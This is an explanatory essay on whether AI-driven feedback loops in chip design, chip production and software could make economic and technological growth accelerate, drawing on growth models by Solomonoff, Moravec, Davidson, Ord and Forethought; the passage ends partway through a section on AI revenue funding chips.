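# Could faster production of computer chips drive an economic and technological acceleration?

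## What chip production is and what it would mean for it to be the key driver

Chip production is the design and manufacture of integrated circuits, the small pieces of silicon whose transistors do the arithmetic in phones, cars and computers. Some of these, called AI chips, do the huge number of multiplications and additions needed to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks them as the most important physical input to AI. Demand exceeds supply, even though the computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

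Some forecasters believe that chip production will determine whether the whole economy starts to grow much faster. More and better chips can run more AI. If AI could do the work of chip engineers, and robots could do the work of the people who build chip factories, they would supply still more and better chips, and each round might take less time than the last. Other forecasters agree that AI could speed up its own development, but expect this to happen through software on existing chips. Still others expect limits on power stations, laboratories, factories and people to keep economic and technological progress close to its usual pace.

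Part of this disagreement is about facts. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for example, the case for a software-only acceleration depends on whether extra research labour can substitute for missing computing power. A fair part of it is also about words, because people switch between the number of chips, their quality and the total in use, and "key driver" has at least three meanings.

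### From a design to a data centre

An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia is the best-known designer. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own chips, and Broadcom co-designs chips with large data-centre operators. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the policy think tank IAPS, engineers decide what the chip should do, write a detailed model of its logic, and use specialised software to turn the model into a physical layout, which they simulate and check for errors before manufacturing begins. A cutting-edge design takes a year or longer, and firms like Nvidia and AMD employ tens of thousands of people.

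Most chip designers own no factory. They send the layout to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Nearly all leading AI chips are made in Taiwan by one company, TSMC. The wafers are polished discs of very pure silicon, 30 centimetres across. A set of photomasks, which work like stencils, carries the layout. Machines lay a thin film of material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project the mask's pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, and etch away whatever the pattern leaves bare. They repeat this layer by layer, through hundreds of steps. Projecting the pattern is called lithography. Its most advanced form uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines for it. The fab runs almost automatically, but engineers and technicians supervise, repair and tune it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli,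 Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the cost of building a cutting-edge fab at tens of billions of dollars.

A fast processor also needs fast memory beside it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of this high-bandwidth memory and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor using a packaging technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has six blocks of memory around one processor. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then build the finished packages into racks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the data centres that house these racks and rent out the computing by the hour to customers including AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the components of the AI chips from four large designers cost about $53 billion in 2025. Buildings, networks, cooling and power supply add substantially to that cost,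 since a single chip draws around 1,000 watts.

### Four quantities

*Chip quality* is how much computation a chip delivers per dollar or per watt. A chip's price is a poor guide to its quality. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. No single number measures quality for every use. When an AI agent works through a long task, memory and the links between chips can matter as much as arithmetic speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for such work recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute, measured in operations per second, grew 2.6-fold.

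*Chip output* is how much new computing capacity the industry makes in a period. Because chips differ in capacity, analysts measure output in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one H100 chip. Output can rise because fabs make more chips or because each chip does more. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPU chips, but the capacity it shipped doubled because the average chip was also more powerful.

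The *installed stock* is all the chips made so far that still run. *Effective compute* is that stock multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. If a better training method reaches the same result with a third of the calculation, it has the same effect as having three times as many chips.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose a world starts with no AI chips, and its fabs deliver a constant 10 million H100-equivalents a year. Suppose also that software efficiency triples each year, the conservative figure that *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses for recent progress.

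| Year | Output (million H100-equivalents) | Installed stock (millions) | Growth of stock | Software efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | – | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 100% | 3 | 60 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 50% | 9 | 270 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 33% | 27 | 1,080 |

Output does not grow. The stock quadruples, but its percentage growth slows each year, and if chips last five years, it levels off at 50 million, when retirements match deliveries. Effective compute rises more than a hundredfold. The same scenario could therefore be called a boom or a standstill, depending on the measure. The table also shows that for the stock to keep doubling every year, output has to keep doubling too.

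### Three meanings of "key driver"

Someone who calls chips the key driver may mean that they have contributed more to past AI progress than anything else has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs to that progress: compute, algorithms and data. Genewein and colleagues split the growth of effective compute into better hardware (about 1.5 times a year), larger investment in hardware (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). On a logarithmic scale, where these factors can be added, the two hardware terms make up about 55 percent of the total. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives much more weight to compute, attributing most of the advance at the frontier to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute and only a modest part to algorithms.

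These figures need some care because training compute can grow without new chips if developers run their old ones for longer. IAPS cites an Epoch AI estimate that longer runs account for about a third of the growth, larger numbers of chips for 40 percent, and better chips for 27 percent. Hardware and software progress are also hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: a new type of neural network, the transformer, and a new balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data. Both changes bring larger gains when a developer has more compute, so much of that "software" progress might not have appeared if compute had not grown.

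A different claim is that chip supply is what limits AI companies now. For 2026 the evidence is good. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply". *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found in September that the company's two most advanced manufacturing processes and its CoWoS packaging were all still in short supply. But the tightest constraint changes over time. Epoch AI judged that it was perhaps memory in late 2025, and it might be electricity if every link in the chip supply chain caught up. A shortage shows where one more dollar would help most this year. It is weak evidence about what will happen over a decade, because companies respond to shortages, as TSMC is doing by speeding up its expansion.

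Forecasters who expect chips to transform the economy need a third, stronger claim, that chips will be the source of future acceleration. This is true only if chips raise the growth rate itself, which they could fail to do even if they matter a great deal.

An input can be the largest contributor to past progress and still fail this last test. Suppose that for ten years the stock of chips doubles annually while software improves by 26 percent a year. Chips then multiply effective compute by about 1,000 and software by about 10. After that, AI takes over the software research, and the yearly improvement rises from 26 percent to 60, then 100, then 200 percent. Human crews still build the fabs, and the stock of chips keeps doubling each year. Effective compute, which used to grow 2.5-fold a year, now grows 3.2-fold, then 4-fold, then 6-fold. All of the acceleration comes from software, even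 though chips still contribute more than software does in the first of those years.

### What it takes for growth to speed up

To find out whether an input can raise the growth rate, economists look for a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes an input to its next round. They measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If one percent more engineers produce 0.4 percent more new designs, the elasticity is 0.4. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, and that the strengths of separate loops add together.

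In a made-up example, chips that are one percent better can run one percent more AI researchers (an elasticity of 1), and one percent more research makes the next year's gain in chip performance, measured in operations per second, 0.7 percent larger. That loop has a strength of 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. Better chips may also directly give researchers a better starting point, with an elasticity of, say, 0.2, which brings the total to 0.9. Chips that are one percent better then lead to a yearly gain only 0.9 percent larger, so the gain shrinks relative to the level of performance and percentage growth slows down. With a total of 1.1, it would speed up. Cunningham and colleagues note that the direct effect, with the number of researchers fixed, is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Any acceleration therefore has to come from closing the longer loop, through AI that does the research.

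The same idea fits in one equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as the standard starting point:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of some technology, dA/dt is its gain per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the pace, and the exponent r is the total elasticity from the previous paragraph. Whether doublings speed up or slow down depends on whether r is above or below 1. The table shows how long each successive doubling of A takes if the first takes two years.

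| Exponent | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Time to grow 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 2 years | 2.8 | 4 | 5.7 | 14.5 years |
| r = 1 | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 years |
| r = 2 | 2 years | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.75 years |

With r below 1, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With r equal to 1, growth is exponential, A(t) = A₀e^(kt), and the doubling time is constant. With r above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means that the growth rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity in the equation at a finite date. For r = 2 the solution is A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(kA₀), or after four years in the table. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this case in 1985, in a model that Ord retells. If AI researchers keep improving the chips they run on, doubling the chips' speed doubles the researchers' speed, and the next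 doubling takes half the time.

A one-off speed-up differs from an acceleration. If AI makes research ten times as fast and the multiple then stays at ten, that raises k but does not change r. In the exponential case, doublings arrive every 0.2 years instead of every 2, but the interval then stays the same. Ord points out that a speed-up like this could still be dramatic, because each year would bring a decade of progress. It could also look like an acceleration during the transition from the old pace to the new one.

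Most estimates in this literature use the letter r in a second sense. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines r as the returns to research, which is the number of times a technology doubles when the total research input to date doubles. If AI does all the research, and the amount of research rises in step with the technology, returns of r give an exponent of 2 − 1/r in the equation above. Returns of 2, for instance, give an exponent of 1.5. Returns exceed 1 exactly when the exponent does, so either number gives the same test for acceleration.

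Ord treats hyperbolic growth as a description of one stretch of a curve that later flattens, and doubts that anyone in the field believes growth would actually become infinite. He adds the idea of generation time, the time needed to go once around a feedback loop. The equation for hyperbolic growth treats feedback as instantaneous, but real feedback comes in rounds, and only finitely many rounds of a fixed length fit into any finite period. However much each round adds, growth cannot reach infinity by a finite date unless the rounds shrink towards zero length. Ord's examples range from seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around itself, to months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to EUV lithography. If the rounds shrink to some minimum length and each one still adds the same percentage, growth speeds up and then settles into a faster exponential. That seems the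 more natural picture for the chip industry, where designs take a year or more.

### Three loops and four views

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and training methods that produce better AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design that improve each chip, and better chips run more AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more fabs and more chips, which run more AI and robots.

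The strengths of the feedback loops add up, so a loop too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself can still make the difference. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes explosive if all the technological loops, together with the extra research that a richer economy can pay for, outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Most forecasters nevertheless emphasize one factor, and there are four views. The first is that better chips will help design better chips, the second that automated factories will multiply the number of chips, and the third that software progress can accelerate without more chips. The fourth is that the rest of the economy sets the pace, whatever happens inside the loops.

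## The view that better chips will help design better chips

The idea that machines could take over the design of machines predates the microprocessor. The British mathematician Irving John Good published it in 1965, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a machine better than itself. "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines," Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He did not estimate how fast machines would improve, and his argument applies to programs as much as to circuits.

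Several later writers tied the argument to hardware, where the rate of progress had been measured. Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of Intel, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Human engineers, thinking at the speed of human brains, produced that trend. Proponents of the chip view ask how the trend would change if the engineers were software running on the chips, so that they thought faster as the chips improved.

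### Two years, one year, six months

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about advanced AI and its risks, gave a very short version in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, whose opening Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because that is how long the engineers need to do the work. Now let AIs running on the chips do the same work. Their first doubling takes two years. After it they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, then three. The total is

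2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and infinitely many doublings fit into it. Yudkowsky's essay put the end of the series in 2021. That date has passed, but its failure says little about the series itself, which can start only when AIs do the whole job of the engineers. They were not doing it in 2021.

A more serious weakness is that every doubling in the series takes the same amount of work. If the easy improvements come first, each doubling takes more work than the last. The returns to research, r, measure how much more. When r is 5, doubling all the research done so far doubles chip performance five times, so each doubling takes about 15 percent more work than the one before (2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15). The table shows Yudkowsky's series recalculated for several values of r.

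| Returns to research | Extra work for each new doubling | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's series | none | 2 years | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 years |
| r = 5 | 15% | 2 years | 1.15 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 4.7 years |
| r = 2.5 | 32% | 2 years | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 5.9 years |
| r = 1 | 100% | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 | no limit |

So the argument can hold even if difficulty rises a good deal, but it fails if returns are 1 or less, because then the extra work cancels all of the extra speed.

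### Solomonoff's equations

Yudkowsky's thinkers get faster, but there are never more of them, and nobody pays for anything. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already written down a version with money in it. It consists of two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and AIs together, with the human community at the start equal to 1. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x, also 1 at the start, and R is yearly spending on AI researchers. The first equation says that the community grows faster when spending is higher or chips are cheaper. The second says that the percentage growth of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose A = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173, so that the human community alone would double x every four years, the trend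 as he saw it. Combining the two gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because of the squared term, c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. If one year's spending at the starting price buys as many AI scientists as there are human ones (R = 1), this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from chips getting cheaper.

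Solomonoff thought the middle case was plausible. He guessed that hardware matching ten thousand human brains, more than enough for the whole community, would cost $100 million by 2025, and he assumed spending of $10 million a year from then on. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

The second equation makes the strong assumption that doubling the number of scientists always doubles the growth rate, whether chips are primitive or already a million times better. This means improvements never get harder to find. Solomonoff warned that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He noted that the cost of computing had kept falling only because radically new technologies (vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits) had arrived in time. He had only faith, based on past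 performance, that more would be discovered. The first equation is also optimistic, because it assumes that money turns into working AI scientists at once, and the model includes no factories.

In an afterthought, he suggested that he might have been too cautious on another point, since a machine with n times the capacity should do more than n times as much science. Its parts would communicate far better than human colleagues can. Growth economists usually assume the reverse, that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. It is hard to tell from data on human researchers which assumption holds for large numbers of AI researchers.

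### How fragile is the infinity?

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) starts from V = exp(W), where V is computer speed and W is the world's knowledge, so each unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, which is Moore's law. If computers add all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V, and the solution is V = −1/t, which becomes infinite at t = 0. Moravec tried to find out how far he could weaken the assumptions before the infinity disappeared.

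In his mixed case, people and computers both contribute, so dW/dt = 1 + V, and the growth rate of computer speed is also 1 + V. Suppose the human-only trend is a doubling every two years, and computers now contribute a twentieth as much as people do. Growth is then only 5 percent faster than it would be without computers, which would be hard to see in noisy data. Yet under this equation, computer speed becomes infinite in less than nine years. If anything like the equation held, a steady historical trend would be poor evidence against a coming acceleration.

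Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so improvements do not all multiply one another. He found that much weaker assumptions still led to infinity, but if speed rises only in proportion to knowledge (V = W), growth is exponential. He then assumed that both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power is then V = W², which again leads to infinity, whereas better chips alone or more chips alone would give exponential growth.

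Four years later Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed how the date of the singularity depends on the strength of the feedback. In his units, x reaches infinity at t = 10 if dx/dt = x^1.1, and at t = 100 if dx/dt = x^1.01. As the exponent approaches 1, the time to reach infinity grows without limit.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that computer power grows double exponentially, meaning that its growth rate itself rises exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) makes computer power proportional to knowledge and has knowledge accumulate in proportion to computer power, which yields ordinary exponential growth. He gets double exponential growth by adding spending on computers that grows exponentially by itself. (The formula he prints at the end is mistaken, because its growth rate rises only linearly, but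 the equations he starts from do give a double exponential.) He cites as evidence that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In his model, though, the growth rate rises only because spending does, so it would stop rising if spending levelled off.

Double exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date. Under Ord's general test, growth does so only if the times needed for successive gains add up to a finite total, as they do when doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. If the doubling times are instead two years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on (2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months), they also keep getting shorter, but their sum has no limit, and growth is roughly double exponential. The two patterns are hard to tell apart from the first few doublings.

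### Using computers and running on them

A common objection is that chip engineers have used computers for decades, so Moore's law must already include the help that chips give to chip design. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) responds with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers receive computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that nobody can copy their technology. He guesses that a doubling would take 17 months instead of 18. But if the engineers were software running on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast.

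For the second case he writes dy/dt = e^y, where y is the time the researchers experience and t is calendar time. This is the 1996 series, except that the researchers upgrade to faster chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling to finish, which shortens the four years to about 2.9. The equation can also account for interruptions. If chips stagnate when the researchers are running at 64 times human speed, and improve again only after they have put in ten years of work, the stagnation lasts about two calendar months.

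Yudkowsky did not think the scenario was realistic, partly because someone would make the researchers smarter as well as faster. He said it also assumes that robotics keeps pace, so that the fast thinkers have equally fast hands and sensors, and that chips are still far from their physical limits. If hands and sensors were the scarce resource, he wrote, their rate of improvement would determine the speed of progress, and one would have to solve the equation again using that rate.

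A reader objected to Yudkowsky's guess about Intel, pointing out that engineers simulate modern chips before making them and that 1998 machines could not run such simulations. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could join many old machines together. Both may have a point. Computers can be indispensable to chip design even if better ones would add little, and acceleration depends on how much better ones would add. The economist Robin Hanson also commented, noting that a loop in which each factor encourages the next need not accelerate, and that the model left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models.

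### A model with four sectors

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues supply those ingredients. Their model belongs to the semi-endogenous tradition, a family of growth models in which ideas get harder to find. Ord traces the central equation to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. Applied to chip quality H, it reads

dH/dt = δ·L^λ·H^(1−β)

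where L is research labour and δ sets the pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort among researchers, and β measures how quickly further percentage gains get harder as chips improve. Solomonoff's second equation is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0, if L is the size of his community. With β above 0, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. The returns to research are r = λ/β, so with λ = 1, returns of 5 correspond to β = 0.2.

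The model has four sectors, and in each of them AI does some share f of the tasks.

| Sector | What it produces | Share of tasks done by AI | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | More efficient AI algorithms | f_S | r_S ≈ 1 |
| Hardware quality | More computation per dollar spent on chips | f_H | r_H = 5 |
| General research | Higher productivity in the economy at large | f_A | r_A = 0.32 |
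| Output | Goods and services, including the chips themselves | f_Y | – |

Growth is explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1 − α) > 1.

The one remaining symbol, α, is capital's share of income in the output sector. Labour receives the rest, 1 − α, which is 0.6.

The terms come from tracing the effects of a 1 percent rise in effective compute while the number of human workers stays fixed. AI labour then also rises by 1 percent. AI does a share f_H of the tasks in hardware research, so research input rises by f_H percent and chips eventually become f_H·r_H percent better. In the same way, software becomes f_S·r_S percent more efficient. In the output sector, the extra AI labour produces more goods, and the economy invests part of this output in further goods and chips. Once that investment has had its full effect, the stock of chips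 is f_Y percent larger.

General research increases chip production indirectly, by first raising productivity by f_A·r_A percent. A more productive economy builds more machines and buildings, which raise output further, so the total gain in output is 1/(1 − α), or about 1.67, times the initial gain. The extra output then pays for more chips.

The sum of the four terms is the percentage increase in effective compute that results from the original 1 percent increase. If the sum is above 1, each round is larger than the last. Moravec's V = W² combined better chips and more chips in much the same way.

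### Why 20 percent is enough

If AI does hardware research but contributes nothing through software, robots or the wider economy, only the term f_H·r_H remains. Automating a fifth of hardware research is then enough to reach the threshold, since 0.2 × 5 = 1.

A fifth is a surprisingly small share, but high returns to research make up for it. If the amount of AI labour doubles and AI does a fifth of the tasks, total research input rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. With returns of 5, chips improve by a factor of 1.15^5, or about 2. The same budget then pays for twice as much AI, and the next round can begin.

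If r_H is halved to 2.5, the same 15 percent increase in research makes chips only 1.41 times as good. The next two rounds improve them by factors of 1.19 and 1.09, and the gains keep shrinking toward zero. AI would have to do 40 percent of hardware research to reach the threshold.

| What AI automates | Contribution to the sum if AI does all of it | Share that reaches the threshold alone |
|---|---|---|
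| Hardware research, r_H = 5 | 5 | 20% |
| Hardware research, r_H = 2.5 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Output | 1 | 100% |
| General research | 0.53 | none |

If AI did the same share of the work in all four sectors, about 13 percent would be enough, or 20 percent if r_H were halved.

This is the strongest argument for putting chip research at the centre. One percentage point of automation there adds as much to the sum as five points in software. The argument rests almost entirely on the value of r_H, which is estimated from past chip progress. It also depends on what counts as automation. In the condition, f_H is an elasticity, the percentage by which research input rises when AI labour grows by 1 percent. An AI tool that every chip designer uses daily contributes little to f_H if doubling the computing power behind it would barely speed up research.

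Yudkowsky's guess about Intel shows how large the difference can be. Ten years of progress at one doubling every 18 months makes computers about a hundred times as good. If that improvement shortens the doubling time from 18 months to 17, the elasticity is only about 0.012, and multiplying by 5 gives 0.06. His guess concerned engineers using ordinary software in 2008, and AI that does engineering work should have a far higher elasticity. Still, a chip company whose engineers all used AI could fall far below the 20 percent that the condition requires.

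### What the threshold says about dates

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in each of the other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity (infinity in the equations) within six years.

With the values above, the sum in this scenario is 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05, about 1.33. Software contributes three quarters of it and hardware research most of the rest. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the combination of loops than for chips in particular, although chips supply most of the margin above 1. That margin is sensitive to the inputs. If r_S were 0.7 instead of 1, the sum would be 1.03, barely above the threshold. If r_H were also halved, the sum would be 0.90 and growth would not explode.

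The six-year figure comes from the model's calibration and does not follow from crossing the threshold. If every process in the model ran at half the speed, the six years would become twelve, but the sum would still be 1.33. Even with the starting speed fixed, the timing depends heavily on how far the economy is past the threshold. The next table shows the hardware loop alone, assuming constant spending on chips, r_H = 5, no duplicated effort (λ = 1), and two years for the first doubling of chip quality.

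| Share of hardware research done by AI | Sum | How much shorter each doubling is than the last | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0% | never |
| 21% | 1.05 | 0.7% | about 290 years |
| 30% | 1.5 | 7% | 30 years |
| 40% | 2 | 13% | 15 years |
| 100% | 5 | 43% | 4.7 years |

If AI did 21 percent of chip research, growth would be explosive by the definition, but the acceleration would be too slow for anyone alive today to notice. A forecast that AI will soon do a fifth of chip research therefore doesn't imply that an explosion is imminent. How quickly AI's share keeps rising after that matters more than reaching a fifth.

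### Where the assumptions are weakest

In the model, research needs only labour, human or artificial. Chip research also needs test wafers, prototype machines and time on measuring equipment. If these make up half of the input to hardware research and their quantity stays fixed, AI that does 20 percent of the labour provides only 10 percent of the total input, and the threshold rises from 20 to 40 percent of the labour. If r_H is also halved, the threshold rises to 80 percent. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because a growing economy would build more equipment and AI might get more out of each experiment. Still, the 20 percent figure is a best case for the loop.

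The human share of the work raises a similar problem. With the elasticity fixed at 0.2, a thousand times as much AI labour raises research input fourfold, even though people still do 80 percent of the tasks. But if every project required all of that human work, infinitely fast AI would save only a fifth of the time, and research could go at most 1.25 times as fast. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks, provided AI takes over further tasks fast enough, though they describe their simulation as simple.

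Another simplification is that new investment buys better chips as soon as research improves them. Real designs must first be tested and manufactured. Adding a fixed delay of one year to each round of Yudkowsky's series gives doublings of 3 years, 2 years, 1.5 years and 1.25 years, which settle at one a year. The series then no longer reaches infinity in a finite time, as Ord's argument about generation time implies. But progress still settles at twice the original pace, enough to make chips a thousand times better every decade. How much the delay limits the loop depends on whether faster research can shorten the delay too.

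Ord also gives a reason the model might understate the acceleration. The model describes an explosion in the quantity of research labour, counting how much human-level labour a given amount of computing can supply. It leaves out the possibility that AI researchers also become more intelligent. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound because AI developers could put effort into intelligence as well. This holds only if the model's other assumptions are sound. Smarter researchers might choose better experiments, but wafers would still take just as long to go through the fab.

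Finally, the returns to chip research, r_H, have to stay high. Past returns come from decades in which engineers could keep shrinking transistors or replace an exhausted technology with a new one. Kurzweil treats such replacements as a regular pattern, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to take over when Moore's law ended, by 2019. Solomonoff treated the belief that replacements will keep arriving as a matter of faith. If better chips sped up chip design, we would find out sooner whether that belief is right. Suppose that physics allows chips to improve another thousandfold, or about ten doublings, and that r_H stays at 5 until then. If chips doubled in performance every two years, they would reach the limit in twenty years. If hardware research were fully automated and there were no delays, they would reach it in less than five years and then stop improving.

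## The view that automated factories will multiply the number of chips

Making better chips requires new ideas, which may get harder to find, and physics will eventually limit further improvement. More chips can be made without new ideas, by copying existing factories. If machines could do all the work of making machines, doubling their number would double the rate at which they made new ones, however many factories already existed. Some forecasters therefore expect the number of chips to eventually matter more than their quality. In their view, research might drive AI's first big gains, but the largest increases in computing power would come later, when robots build fabs and the fabs supply chips for more robots.

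Copying alone produces growth with a constant doubling time. This corresponds to an exponent of exactly 1 in the growth equation, the border between slowing down and speeding up, so small effects determine which happens. Each doubling takes less time than the last if robots also find ways to build better robots, and more time if mines have to dig deeper for poorer ore.

### Once around the loop

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a chip-production loop in which robots mine and transport raw materials, and other machines refine them into silicon, metals and chemicals. Factories turn these into the parts of a chip factory, or fab, and its equipment, including lithography machines. Robots build the fab, install the equipment and keep it running. Data centres use the fab's chips to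 run more AI, some of which controls robots and some of which designs better ones. Robot factories build more robots, and the larger workforce starts on the next mines and fabs.

Automated factories can sustain growth in chip production only if every stage of the supply chain grows. If robots doubled the number of fabs while people kept assembling lithography machines at the old pace, the new fabs would stand half empty. Automating only the last stage, in which builders assemble finished parts into a fab, would therefore bring a quick gain but not lasting growth. Lasting growth would require automation to extend back to the machines that make the machines used to build extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography equipment.

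Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, chip research second and chip production last. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies already have the data and the workflows. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and testing an idea requires physical experiments. Production also requires all kinds of manual work, and robotics has advanced slowly compared with other areas of AI.

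The last gap could be short. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since remote jobs require spatial reasoning and real-time control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Binder thinks these machines lacked a cheap and competent operator.

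### Forethought's odds

Forethought gives rough odds that each loop, once fully automated, would make progress accelerate without help from the other two.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new AI | 50% | 12 OOMs |
| Chip technology | Many months to update fabs and make the new chips | 65% | 6 OOMs |
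| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 80% | 5 OOMs on Earth, 9 more with all of the sun's output |

(The same article's summary puts the room for software improvement at 13 orders of magnitude.) The odds leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of an acceleration is lower.

The 50 percent for software reflects an estimate that each doubling of research effort yields about 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology, Forethought starts from the historical figure of about five doublings and lowers it, because AI would add thinking but no laboratory equipment and because chips are now closer to their physical limits. The 80 percent for chip production is based mostly on the copying argument. Doubling the robots doubles what they build, and any improvement in the robots pushes growth towards acceleration. Scarce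 raw materials would slow growth, but Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

Forethought puts the odds at 75 percent for the software and chip technology loops together, and at 90 percent for all three. If the three individual odds were independent, the chance that at least one loop was strong enough would be 96.5 percent, even without any reinforcement between the loops. The 90 percent figure makes sense if one mistake, such as underestimating physical bottlenecks, could make all three individual estimates too high.

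The estimates of how much further each could improve or grow are even less certain. Forethought supposes that the first AI to match top human experts might take 10^29 operations to train, while a human brain learns with about 10^24. Matching the brain's efficiency would give five orders of magnitude, and the other seven are a guess about how far software could surpass it. Chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude with the current type of technology, and by six if they approached Landauer's limit, the least energy that conventional computing can use. How far production could grow depends on how much energy industry can capture.

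On these numbers, chip quantity has the least room to grow of the three on Earth, with 5 of the 23 orders of magnitude. It has the most room only if industry spreads into space and captures all of the sun's output, which would give it 14 of 32. Quantity would therefore contribute the most in the end only over a very long period, or if software has less room to improve than Forethought assumes. Production could still determine when the acceleration happens. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software and chip research are too weak to sustain it, and AI progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace. Progress speeds up only as robots build more fabs, until doublings take months or less. In another scenario, a burst of software progress comes first and produces technology that shortens the delays in building chips.

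### Paying for chips with AI revenue

A slower version of the loop can run before robots are ready, with people still building the fabs. AI companies spend their revenue on chips, or investors advance the money because they expect revenue later. The added chips run more AI, which does more paid work and makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can buy more chips.

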